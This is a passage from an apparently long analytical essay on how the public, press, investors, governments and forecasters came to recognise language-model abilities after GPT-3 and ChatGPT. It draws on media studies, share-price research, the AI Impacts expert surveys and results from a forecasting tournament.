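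Excitement about GPT-3 began among users in July. Sharif Shameem, a web developer, posted a demonstration in which he described parts of a web page in plain English, such as "a button that looks like a watermelon", and GPT-3 wrote the code for them. According to minimaxir, the post went viral and caught the attention of venture capitalists. Others used the model to write short stories, guitar music and business memos. John Carmack, the programmer behind the game Doom, wrote that the discovery that it could more or less write code gave him "a slight shiver".

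On 19 July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much" and that the model still had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes. The next day Tech Brew's *GPT-3 Generates Hype in Closed Beta* quoted him and reported a test by the developer Kevin Lacker in which GPT-3 answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. At about the same time, MIT Technology Review published one of the first long articles on the model, headlined *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*.

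The press therefore took about two weeks to report the product and more than seven to discuss the ability at length. Later writers sometimes date GPT-3's release too late. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a survey of the field, says that OpenAI unveiled GPT-3 in July 2020, which is when people noticed it. Counting from that date would show almost no press delay.

Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months after it could have been ready, so the true starting date is earlier than May 2020.

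### Why trying it changed minds

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that he set out to show his research group that GPT-3 was a party trick. He expected it to fail his logic questions, which would show that it had only memorised its training text. After several tries he had to admit that it was much more than that. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania gave it the tasks that his recent doctoral students had worked on. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken one of them five years, and had what he called a "career-existential crisis".

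Both men had probably seen the benchmark scores, or could have. The scores compared GPT-3 with the best specialised system for each task, and on many tasks it came second. When they typed in a problem of their own, they learned that it could make a decent attempt at something nobody had prepared it for.

Gwern's explanation is that sampling, which means having a model generate text and reading it, can prove that the model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a failure may be caused by the prompt. One SuperGLUE task asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In the comments on his post, nostalgebraist listed it among the tasks where GPT-3 had levelled off and would probably never catch up with fine-tuned models. Another commenter later reported that someone had closed half the gap just by rewriting the prompt.

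Seeing one good output on Twitter is weaker evidence of a model's quality than trying the model. For jokes in the style of his own tweets, minimaxir judged 30 to 40% of GPT-3's attempts usable, compared with 5 to 10% of GPT-2's. If the true rates were 35% and 7.5% and each attempt was independent, someone who made ten attempts would get at least one good joke 99% of the time with GPT-3 and 54% of the time with GPT-2. Readers who saw only the best of the ten would have more trouble telling the models apart than a user who saw them all. Because of failure rates like these, minimaxir thought GPT-3 unsuitable for most commercial products.

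OpenAI chose who could test its claims about GPT-3, and few critics had the chance. In August Synced's *As Its GPT-3 Model Wows the World* reported that Gary Marcus, a New York University professor known for criticising neural networks, had repeatedly asked for access without getting it. The philosopher Raphaël Millière, who had used the model through a text adventure game, said that a proper assessment required the API and many trials per task, and that most researchers could not get access.

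Even researchers who were convinced did not always change what they worked on. Bowman recalled that for a while academics frowned on studies mainly about GPT-3, because it was a private product that they had to pay to use. Critics called such work "API science" and said nobody could reproduce it. Anna Rogers, now at the IT University of Copenhagen, dropped plans for a new benchmark because she thought it would amount to testing a company's product for free. Bowman recalled that the field was still divided in the summer of 2022 and fully changed direction only after ChatGPT came out that November.

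### The rival laboratories

In 2020 Gwern doubted that Google or DeepMind would respond to GPT-3, because he thought neither believed in scaling. They had the computers, money and staff, he wrote, but "they lack a vision". He also thought an arms race was unlikely.

Gwern was wrong about DeepMind. It finished Gopher, a language model that Cottier rates as better than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. It had begun work on larger language models before GPT-3 appeared, so the paper probably sped up the project rather than starting it. But DeepMind published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, so its public response came about 18 months after the paper, and Gwern had no way of knowing about the earlier work.

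Cottier otherwise largely agrees with Gwern about the leading laboratories. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power, but were slow because they didn't realise how useful such a model would be or how predictably it would improve with size. Google followed with PaLM in 2022. Cottier calls publicity about GPT-3's abilities the biggest accelerating factor in the cases he studied, but admits that many of his estimates are uncertain.

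For everyone else the main obstacle was money. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, and that computing for the whole project, including failed attempts and experiments, cost about $49 million. A team at Meta was the first to set out to copy the model and succeed, releasing OPT-175B in May 2022. By then better chips and shared software had cut the cost of the final run to roughly $1.7 million. Much of the two years after GPT-3 went on waiting for costs to fall and finding people who could train such a model, so the delay is a poor measure of how long Meta took to believe in GPT-3.

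### Investors and governments

Microsoft was among the first to pay for GPT-3. A licence that OpenAI (2020) announced on 22 September let Microsoft use the model in its own products. Microsoft had already been OpenAI's partner since 2019 and had supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained the model.

Venture capitalists noticed GPT-3 in July, as soon as there were demonstrations. The venture firm a16z discussed what it meant for start-ups, but remarked that the examples going round were cherry-picked. Minimaxir warned investors that every start-up would be renting the same model, so none would have an advantage, and that nobody yet knew what OpenAI would charge. OpenAI had no share price from which to judge what ordinary investors thought. The jump in Nvidia's value that followed ChatGPT's success came nearly three years later.

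Governments showed even fewer signs of having noticed. GPT-3 prompted no equivalent of South Korea's trillion won, though officials could have read about the model. In February 2021 *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3, described participants' surprise that such abilities had come merely from more parameters and data. The AI Index, which is written partly for policymakers, covered the model in March. The European Commission's draft AI Act, published in April, sorted systems by their intended use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models like GPT-3.

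The pandemic is part of the explanation, and Gwern thinks it distracted everyone. Ministers also had no event like the match in Seoul to watch, and the public could not try the model directly. What public money did go to large language models went through research bodies. French agencies gave computing time worth about €3 million to BigScience, an international research project that released its model, BLOOM, for public download in 2022.

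## ChatGPT, 2022 to 2024: the public and the press noticed an ability that already existed

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone with an account could use for free. More than a million people tried it within five days. Over the next few months, reporters, investors and legislators who had paid little attention to GPT-3 began to treat language models as important, although OpenAI had been selling access to very similar models for most of 2022.

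### What was new on 30 November

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to continue a text, so a request could produce more requests instead of an answer. Someone who asked it to explain the moon landing to a child might get a list of other things to explain. In January 2022 the company released InstructGPT, which it had trained further to do what the prompt asked. At ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling model to InstructGPT. ChatGPT was based on a model that had finished training early in 2022, one of the GPT-3.5 series that succeeded GPT-3.

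The extra training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Others then ranked several of the model's replies to the same message, and engineers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the chatbot generated more replies, and an algorithm adjusted its weights to increase the scores they received from the reward model. AlphaGo had also improved by trial and error, using wins and losses as its reward. Conversations have no winner, so the chatbot's training used the reward model's scores instead.

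OpenAI illustrated the result by asking both models to describe how Christopher Columbus came to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT accepted the false premise and wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT responded that he had died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway.

*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, March 2023) reports interviews with four people who had worked on ChatGPT. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that ChatGPT's scores on standard benchmarks did not differ much from earlier models' scores. Jan Leike, who led the company's work on making models do what users want, said that the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year.

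Schulman found ChatGPT better than earlier models at working out what a user meant, and Liam Fedus, another scientist on the project, said that the conversational training data had helped a great deal. ChatGPT offered a new ability to people who had never heard of a prompt, but a programmer who knew how to write prompts could have got most of the same answers in the spring of 2022.

OpenAI had also dropped its waiting list in November 2021, a year before the launch, so people in the countries it served could open an account and type requests into a test page called the playground. Altman (2025) writes in *Reflections* that the company noticed how much developers enjoyed talking to the model there, and built a demonstration around this with the working title "Chat With GPT-3.5". He has also said that he kept urging developers to build such a product and expected one of them to do it. But for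 a long time OpenAI's own rules had forbidden customers to build many kinds of chatbot, so the company caused part of the delay.

Few people paid for the models in the meantime. Citing company documents, Kahn (2023) reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that OpenAI expected less than $30 million in revenue for 2022. With ChatGPT to attract customers, it forecast $200 million for 2023.

### Why OpenAI expected so little

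OpenAI's staff knew what the model could do, but they badly misjudged how people would react. Schulman told Manke, of the University of California, Berkeley, that the much stronger GPT-4 had finished training before ChatGPT came out, so nobody at the company was very excited about the weaker model. About 30 or 40 friends and relatives had tried the chatbot and liked it, but none of them raved about it.

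Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that early testers had not known what to talk to the chatbot about. The company put it aside and tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but that went badly, partly because suitable data was lacking. It then released ChatGPT almost as a last resort. According to a 2025 episode of OpenAI's podcast, the night before the release the company was still deciding whether to launch.

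OpenAI announced ChatGPT with a blog post and one tweet from Altman, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch, according to a press report quoted by Willison (2023). Some who noticed it bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, about a tenth of the number who had used it after five days. Altman told investors in January that he too would have expected about a tenth of the excitement.

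Executives have reasons to sound modest about a success, and Kahn notes that OpenAI was raising money at the time. But seven named people gave similar accounts to different interviewers, and the bets suggest that at least some of them had said the same beforehand.

Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that people who work on the models every day "forget how surprising they can be" to outsiders. She and her colleagues were comparing ChatGPT with GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022 but stayed private until 14 March 2023, while most of the public had nothing to compare it with, or only the clumsy chatbots on company websites.

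The same familiarity shaped OpenAI's safety checks. Agarwal said the staff did not think of ChatGPT as a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already in use and they considered it safe enough. They had outsiders try to break the chatbot, found only faults that GPT-3.5 shared, and went ahead with the release. But she said many problems the company already knew about became critical once the chatbot went viral. The model's abilities had hardly changed, but far more people could now misuse them.

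### Google and Meta

Google had similar technology and was holding it back. It had announced LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation, in May 2021, and DeepMind had described a chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022. The Decoder's launch report, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* (2022), mentioned both. Google's specialists already knew what a chatbot could do, but its executives learned from ChatGPT how many people wanted one.

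On 21 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Two days later, Reuters pointed out a factual error in an advertisement for Bard, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by nearly 8%, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. Google began admitting the public to Bard on 21 March.

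Meta, which owns Facebook, had already released language models to the public with less success. Its chatbot BlenderBot 3 came out in August 2022. On 15 November it launched Galactica, a language model for scientists, and withdrew the public demonstration three days later because critics had shown that it made up plausible nonsense. ChatGPT, released two weeks after Galactica, also made things up, as OpenAI admitted in its launch post, but the public mostly forgave it. OpenAI had promised less, and a wrong answer matters less in a chat than in a scientific reference tool.

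LeCun, who in Florence had called AlexNet a turning point, was now Meta's chief AI scientist. In January 2023 he told reporters that ChatGPT was "not particularly innovative" in its underlying techniques, and Schulman and Leike said much the same. But on 24 February Meta released its own language model, LLaMA, to researchers. Three days later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new product group for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound).

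These companies had had the ability for a year or more, so their delay was mostly in acting on it. Bowman recalled that academic language researchers also changed direction after the launch. Researchers' forecasts of AI progress jumped in the next large survey.

### Eighteen news websites

The trade press noticed ChatGPT at once. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) reported on it the day it was released, along with a new GPT-3.5 model for developers. Coverage changed more in the publications that most people read.

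Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before the launch with the six months after. They took the 25 most visited English-language news sites and dropped those that required a subscription, which left eight American, five British and five Indian sites. They searched each site through Google for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "Machine Learning", and found 15,539 articles. Removing duplicates, articles in other languages and those that did not mention AI in their text left 5,846.

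The monthly average rose from 132 before the launch to 842 after it, a little more than sixfold. The paper's abstract gives a tenfold rise, which does not match these counts. Articles also mentioned AI more often, 11.8 times on average, up from 8.8, which suggests AI was more often their main subject.

The rise in AI coverage varied by outlet. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample and 3.5% of those on MSN, which republishes other outlets' stories, dated from before the launch. All five Indian sites had published very little on AI and then increased their coverage about tenfold, while BuzzFeed's coverage only tripled. Forbes had published the most about AI before ChatGPT, and still published more than six times as much afterwards. Forbes readers were far more likely than Fox News readers to hear about language models in the summer of 2022.

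The tone also changed. Two people separately read 400 sentences that mentioned AI together with words for danger, warning or crime. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% and 31% of the sentences from before the launch, and in 64% and 67.5% of those from after it. Much of the increase came from specific worries such as fraud, but sentences about unspecified threats also roughly doubled.

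The sixfold rise is probably too high. One of the search terms, "ChatGPT", could match only articles published from 30 November onward. Ryazanov and colleagues also warn that Google may favour recent pages. The sample left out subscription sites, including the New York Times, which had covered deep learning since 2012, so it understates how much the press as a whole had noticed. Image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney had also been attracting attention since the summer, so some of the growth might have happened without ChatGPT. Still, between half and three-quarters of the later articles on most sites mentioned ChatGPT by name, and no plausible correction would eliminate a rise this large.

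### Share prices in the first two weeks

OpenAI had no listed shares, so researchers looked for ChatGPT's effect on other companies. Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, asked whether investors had favoured firms whose employees did work that ChatGPT could speed up.

They began with an official American database of 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT could at least halve the time it took without loss of quality, 0.5 if this required extra software built on ChatGPT, and 0 otherwise. A later OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, assigned the scores using definitions that other researchers had written with OpenAI. Its scores closely matched those that human assistants gave to a sample of tasks. About 14% of tasks scored 1 and 22% scored 0.5.

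An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks. A firm's exposure is

E = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃ + …

where each s is the share of the firm's staff in one occupation and x is that occupation's exposure. White-collar occupations averaged 40%, and manual and service occupations 9%. A firm with half its staff in each would have an exposure of 24.5%. The 2,518 listed firms in the study averaged 35%. Among the largest, IBM had the highest exposure, while Starbucks, Walmart and Tesla were near the bottom.

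Eisfeldt and colleagues sorted the firms into five groups by exposure and compared the share returns of the top and bottom groups from 30 November to 14 December. After adjusting for movements in the whole market, they found that the most exposed firms returned 0.44% a day more than the least exposed, or almost 5% over the eleven trading days. A fuller adjustment for common influences on share prices reduced the gap to 0.35% a day. The gap remained when they left out technology firms or compared firms only within the same industry. They found no significant gap just before or just after this period.

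The first version of the paper, by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), also suggests that prices took several weeks to absorb the news. The gap had passed 9% by the end of March, and part of the increase came early that month, shortly before GPT-4 appeared. Eisfeldt and colleagues could not measure the effect of GPT-4 in the same way, because people already knew it was coming.

In March 2023, managers or analysts mentioned generative AI in 27% of earnings calls held by firms in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Outside software and related industries, the figure was 13%.

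The share-price result comes from only one launch, and other news reached investors in the same fortnight. On the afternoon of 30 November Jerome Powell, the head of the American central bank, signalled that interest rates would rise more slowly, and the S&P 500 gained about 3%. On 13 December inflation figures came in lower than forecast. The adjustments should remove much of the effect of this news, but office-based firms may have responded to interest rates differently from shops and restaurants for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. The study also compares two groups of firms, so it can't show whether ChatGPT raised or lowered the value of the stock market as a whole.

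Olivier Dessaint, who discussed the paper at a conference, asked in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"* (2025) whether its definition of exposure had shaped its conclusion. Eisfeldt and colleagues argue that investors expected firms to save money by replacing staff. But they measured exposure by whether the same task could be done in half the time, which may pick out the jobs where replacement is most likely. Dessaint also calculated from their estimates that firms would have lost value if ChatGPT could help their staff only with secondary tasks. He found this hard to understand because such help should make workers more productive.

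Investors' delay is hard to measure mainly because it is unclear what they learned on 30 November. Models that could speed up office work had been on sale for months, and InstructGPT's customers could have made much the same list of exposed firms. Investors were months late if they were responding to that ability, but prompt if they were responding to the public's enthusiasm, which was new. The study can't separate the two explanations.

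### Nvidia, six months later

Investors took longer to revalue Nvidia, which made the chips. Its shares ended 2022 slightly below their price on the day before the launch, then about doubled over the next five months. On 24 May 2023, the company forecast sales of $11 billion for that quarter, when analysts had expected about $7 billion. Its shares rose 24% the next day, adding about $200 billion to its market value, the one-day gain that Witt described.

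In December 2022, anyone could have learned that language models ran on Nvidia's chips, but people outside the industry couldn't know how many more chips Google, Microsoft and Meta would order, or how soon. Nvidia's forecast gave investors that information, so most of the jump in its share price on 25 May 2023 was probably a response to new information rather than a late reaction to ChatGPT. The rise earlier in the year is harder to explain that way. UCLA Anderson Review's *They're Calling It the AI Bull Market* describes a shock at ChatGPT's launch, a cooler period, and then renewed bidding for companies exposed to AI.

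Microsoft had privileged information and acted much sooner. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $2 billion that neither company had disclosed when Kahn's magazine reported it in January 2023. That month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more.

### Governments

Italy's government was the first to act against ChatGPT. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority announced an order that led OpenAI to block the service there for about four weeks. China published draft rules for generative AI in April, and the final version took effect on 15 August.

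A US Senate subcommittee heard evidence from Altman on 16 May 2023. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a clone of his voice reading a statement that ChatGPT had written. Altman recommended that a new agency license the most powerful models. Gary Marcus, the critic who had failed to get access to GPT-3 in 2020, sat beside him. Congress had passed no general law on AI by the end of 2024.

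President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government and report the results of their safety tests. That threshold is roughly 320 times the computation used to train GPT-3. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States also announced institutes to test such models.

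ChatGPT was only one cause of this. By the time of the Senate hearing, OpenAI had released GPT-4, thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training stronger systems, and Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the risks. ChatGPT made these warnings easier for politicians to understand, since they or their staff could try the technology.

### Did the European Union act first?

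Part of the European Union had begun to deal with general-purpose AI before ChatGPT existed. The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose systems. The Council, which represents the member governments, began to address this gap that autumn, and its first proposal, in November 2021, largely exempted such systems.

A year later the Council of the EU had changed its position. The member states' ambassadors agreed a new text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT appeared, and ministers adopted it on 6 December without further negotiation. The text had a separate section on "general purpose AI systems", which it defined with examples including question answering and translation. If customers might put such a system to high-risk uses, its provider would have to meet some of the requirements for high-risk systems.

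The Council's text covered general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's success, so that success cannot explain the coverage. Officials had recognised that the technology was a problem for their law but had not decided what to do about it. The coverage was thin because the Council left the Commission to decide later which requirements would apply and how, and let providers escape them by ruling out high-risk uses in good faith.

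ChatGPT did affect the EU's AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position on the Act that included specific duties for "foundation models", large models that others can adapt to many purposes. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules of this kind in November, but negotiators reached a deal in December. The final Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of its training data. It presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about 32 times GPT-3's total, pose a systemic risk, and their providers must also test them and report serious incidents. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

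### The delay counted twice

The table shows how long each response took, counted both from the GPT-3 paper of 28 May 2020 and from the launch of ChatGPT 916 days later. It includes the general public as well as the four audiences.

| Audience | Response | Date | Days from GPT-3 | Days from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | A million people have tried ChatGPT | 5 December 2022 | 921 | 5 |
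| Specialists | Google's reported "code red" | 21 December 2022 | 937 | 21 |
| Press | Popular news sites greatly increase coverage | December 2022 | 917 to 947 | 1 to 31 |
| Investors | Exposed firms gain almost 5% on others | 14 December 2022 | 930 | 14 |
| Investors | Nvidia rises 24% in a day | 25 May 2023 | 1,092 | 176 |
| Policymakers | EU ambassadors agree text on general-purpose AI | 18 November 2022 | 904 | −12 |
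| Policymakers | US Senate hearing | 16 May 2023 | 1,083 | 167 |
| Policymakers | US executive order | 30 October 2023 | 1,250 | 334 |
| Policymakers | Bletchley summit | 1 November 2023 | 1,252 | 336 |
| Policymakers | EU AI Act in force | 1 August 2024 | 1,526 | 610 |

Measured from ChatGPT's release, the White House took about 24 times as long to issue its executive order as investors took to raise their valuations of the exposed firms, but measured from GPT-3's release it took only a third longer. Most of the time between GPT-3 and the executive order passed before any large audience was paying attention, and slow government action accounts for the smaller part.

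The fourteen days given for investors is the length of the window that Eisfeldt and colleagues chose, not a measured reaction time. The table's dates for specialists and the press are late because they mark when large companies and popular news sites responded. Potts and Callison-Burch had already changed their minds about language models by trying GPT-3, and a few reporters had written about it at length in July 2020.

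GPT-3 is also too early a starting point for some of what people admired in ChatGPT. The 2020 model was worse at following instructions, and a person without practice would have got much less out of it. Counting from January 2022, when OpenAI released InstructGPT, makes each delay about ten months longer than the last column of the table shows. A million people signed up for ChatGPT in its first five days, about ten months after InstructGPT's release, and the executive order came after about 21 months.

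## Surveys and forecasting tournaments, 2016 to 2026: how far expert opinion moved, and when

In a survey from the summer of 2022, AI researchers gave numerical answers on a known date, before anyone could know how things would turn out. The survey therefore doesn't depend on memory, unlike Sam Bowman's 2025 statement to Quanta Magazine that language researchers were still divided over GPT-3 that summer.

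The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing forecasts because he found that experts agreed so little. In the 1980s respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would happen next, according to Harford (2026) in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock's later tournaments identified superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts who are not necessarily experts in the subject.

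Repeated forecasts also help measure how quickly experts recognise progress. Suppose a researcher says in 2022 that machines will have some ability by 2060. If nothing surprises her over the next year, she should still say 2060 in 2023. If she says 2047, she has learned something or changed her mind about what she already knew. Over many surveys, her date should move later about as often as earlier, because if she expected to give an earlier date next time, she should give it now. A group whose dates keep moving earlier has probably been too slow to recognise progress.

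Forecasts measure recognition only indirectly, because they reflect how specialists interpreted a result rather than when they first heard of it. A researcher could accept everything the GPT-3 paper reported and still think it had little bearing on forecasts for 2060.

### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 results and compares them with those from 2016. AI Impacts recruited from two conferences in 2022 and added four other conferences or publications in 2023. Almost all the 2023 questions were identical to the earlier ones, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

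For one question, respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They were to consider feasibility, not adoption, to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. A gamma distribution suits waiting times because it gives no probability to dates in the past. The even-odds date is the year when the average reaches 50%. If three respondents put the chance of such machines by 2040 at 80%, 50% and 20%, the average is 50% and the even-odds date is 2040.

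Another question asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Even-odds date, every task | Even-odds date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, DeepMind largely solved the problem of predicting the shapes of single proteins and OpenAI released GPT-3, but the forecast date for machines doing every task moved by only one year. Even that change may mean nothing. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in the preprint of the same paper that AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's date as 2059, and that small changes to its code and data cleaning made it 2060. The forecast date for machines doing every occupation was 28 years later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 one.

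Respondents in 2022 were also less likely than in 2016 to feel that progress was speeding up. In 2016, 67% said their own area of AI had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. That share fell to 56% in 2022 and was 60% in 2023. These results fit Bowman's memory of a divided field, although the survey covered every kind of AI research. At the time of the 2022 survey, the GPT-3 paper was two years old and InstructGPT had been on sale for about half a year.

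The forecast date for all tasks then moved 13 years earlier in fourteen months, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues found both changes statistically significant among the respondents they tested. Forecasts for specific abilities changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a good school history essay, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. So opinions about the distant future, which are the hardest to check, moved the most.

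### The same question with answers 69 years apart

The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could do every job by 2116. These forecasts seem inconsistent, because a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The gap between the two dates was 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

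Grace and colleagues call this surprising and do not know the cause. The question about occupations did not include an instruction to assume that science would continue undisrupted. It also followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Grace and colleagues add that some people may have read "occupations" as including more physical work, or thought about when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

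A second framing effect came from whether a question asked for years or probabilities. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event happening. The rest gave the chance that it would happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that could do every task, respondents who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

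That difference is larger than the 13-year change that attracted attention in 2023. But it can't have caused the change, because AI Impacts used the same mixture of questions in both surveys. Even the half of the 2023 respondents with the later forecast, 34 years, expected such machines sooner than the 2022 respondents as a whole, who forecast 37 years. The surveys are therefore a poor guide to when such machines will arrive, but a better guide to whether researchers have changed their minds.

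The forecast year also depends on how the answers are combined. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and averaging them both require judgement. An analyst who took the median date instead of averaging the probabilities could get a different year from the same answers.

### Did ChatGPT cause the change in 2023?

The surveys can't separate the effect of ChatGPT, the obvious explanation for the change, from the effects of GPT-4, Bard, the public letters about the dangers of AI and Anthropic's first two Claude models, which also came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Surveys in November 2022 and January 2023 would have helped, but AI Impacts did not run them.

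The two surveys also used different samples. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four new sources had much the same opinions as those from the original two, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the change. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a short summary of the results, objected that only 15% of those invited had responded, and that researchers who were not worried about AI may not have opened the survey. Grace and colleagues checked whether particular groups were less likely to respond and found that most responded at similar rates. That check can't detect a difference in opinion between researchers who responded and those with similar careers who didn't. Such a bias wouldn't affect the comparison if it was the same in both years, but ChatGPT could have changed who was interested enough to respond.

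*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also leaves open whether the 2023 respondents were responding to evidence or following a habit. Forecasters have long tended to put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were asked. The 2023 respondents gave it even odds of arriving within 24 years, which fits that pattern. But the equivalent figures in 2016 and 2022 were 45 and 38 years, so habit would not explain why the forecasts fell into that range only in 2023.

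The 2023 result was also similar to an earlier one. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey of experts from 2012 and 2013, when AlexNet was new. The median respondent gave an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by a date between 2040 and 2050. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, but ChatGPT may have moved researchers' forecasts back to about where some experts' forecasts had been ten years earlier.

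If the 13-year change in the surveys reflects most AI researchers recognising the importance of language models, they did so between early August 2022 and late October 2023, 26 to 41 months after the GPT-3 paper.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 on threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. AI Impacts was surveying researchers at almost exactly the same time. The tournament's 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in these subjects. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, it had four stages, and the organisers rewarded participants for giving persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy. It closed about a month before ChatGPT's release.

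Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions. Three were about language model benchmarks: MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). The fourth was about the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

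| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

It is fairer to count the misses on the four results as one large mistake than as four, because anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to be wrong on all of them. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

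The Olympiad question also had a built-in bias, because it asked for a year and so could be scored early only if an AI won early. If none had won by mid-2025, the question would have stayed open, and forecasters who had expected a win by then would not yet have lost points.

The participants underestimated AI but overestimated progress in some other technologies, so their low forecasts for AI were not part of a general pessimism about new technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Participants also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as the machines did.

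*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute's full report, found that superforecasters and experts in the relevant subject were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individuals in neither group beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the extended trend.

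The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Extending a trend doesn't always predict AI progress well, as AlQuraishi's forecast for protein prediction showed.

The tournament results also don't show whose long-term views to trust, because participants who were more accurate on the resolved questions were about as worried about human extinction as the others.

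### How surprising was the Olympiad gold?

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), just enough for gold. Weeks later, *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued that the results revealed little about new abilities.

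Its argument rests on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who gives harder problems higher numbers and calls those rated 50 "brutal". A typical Olympiad has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 the five problems that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or below.

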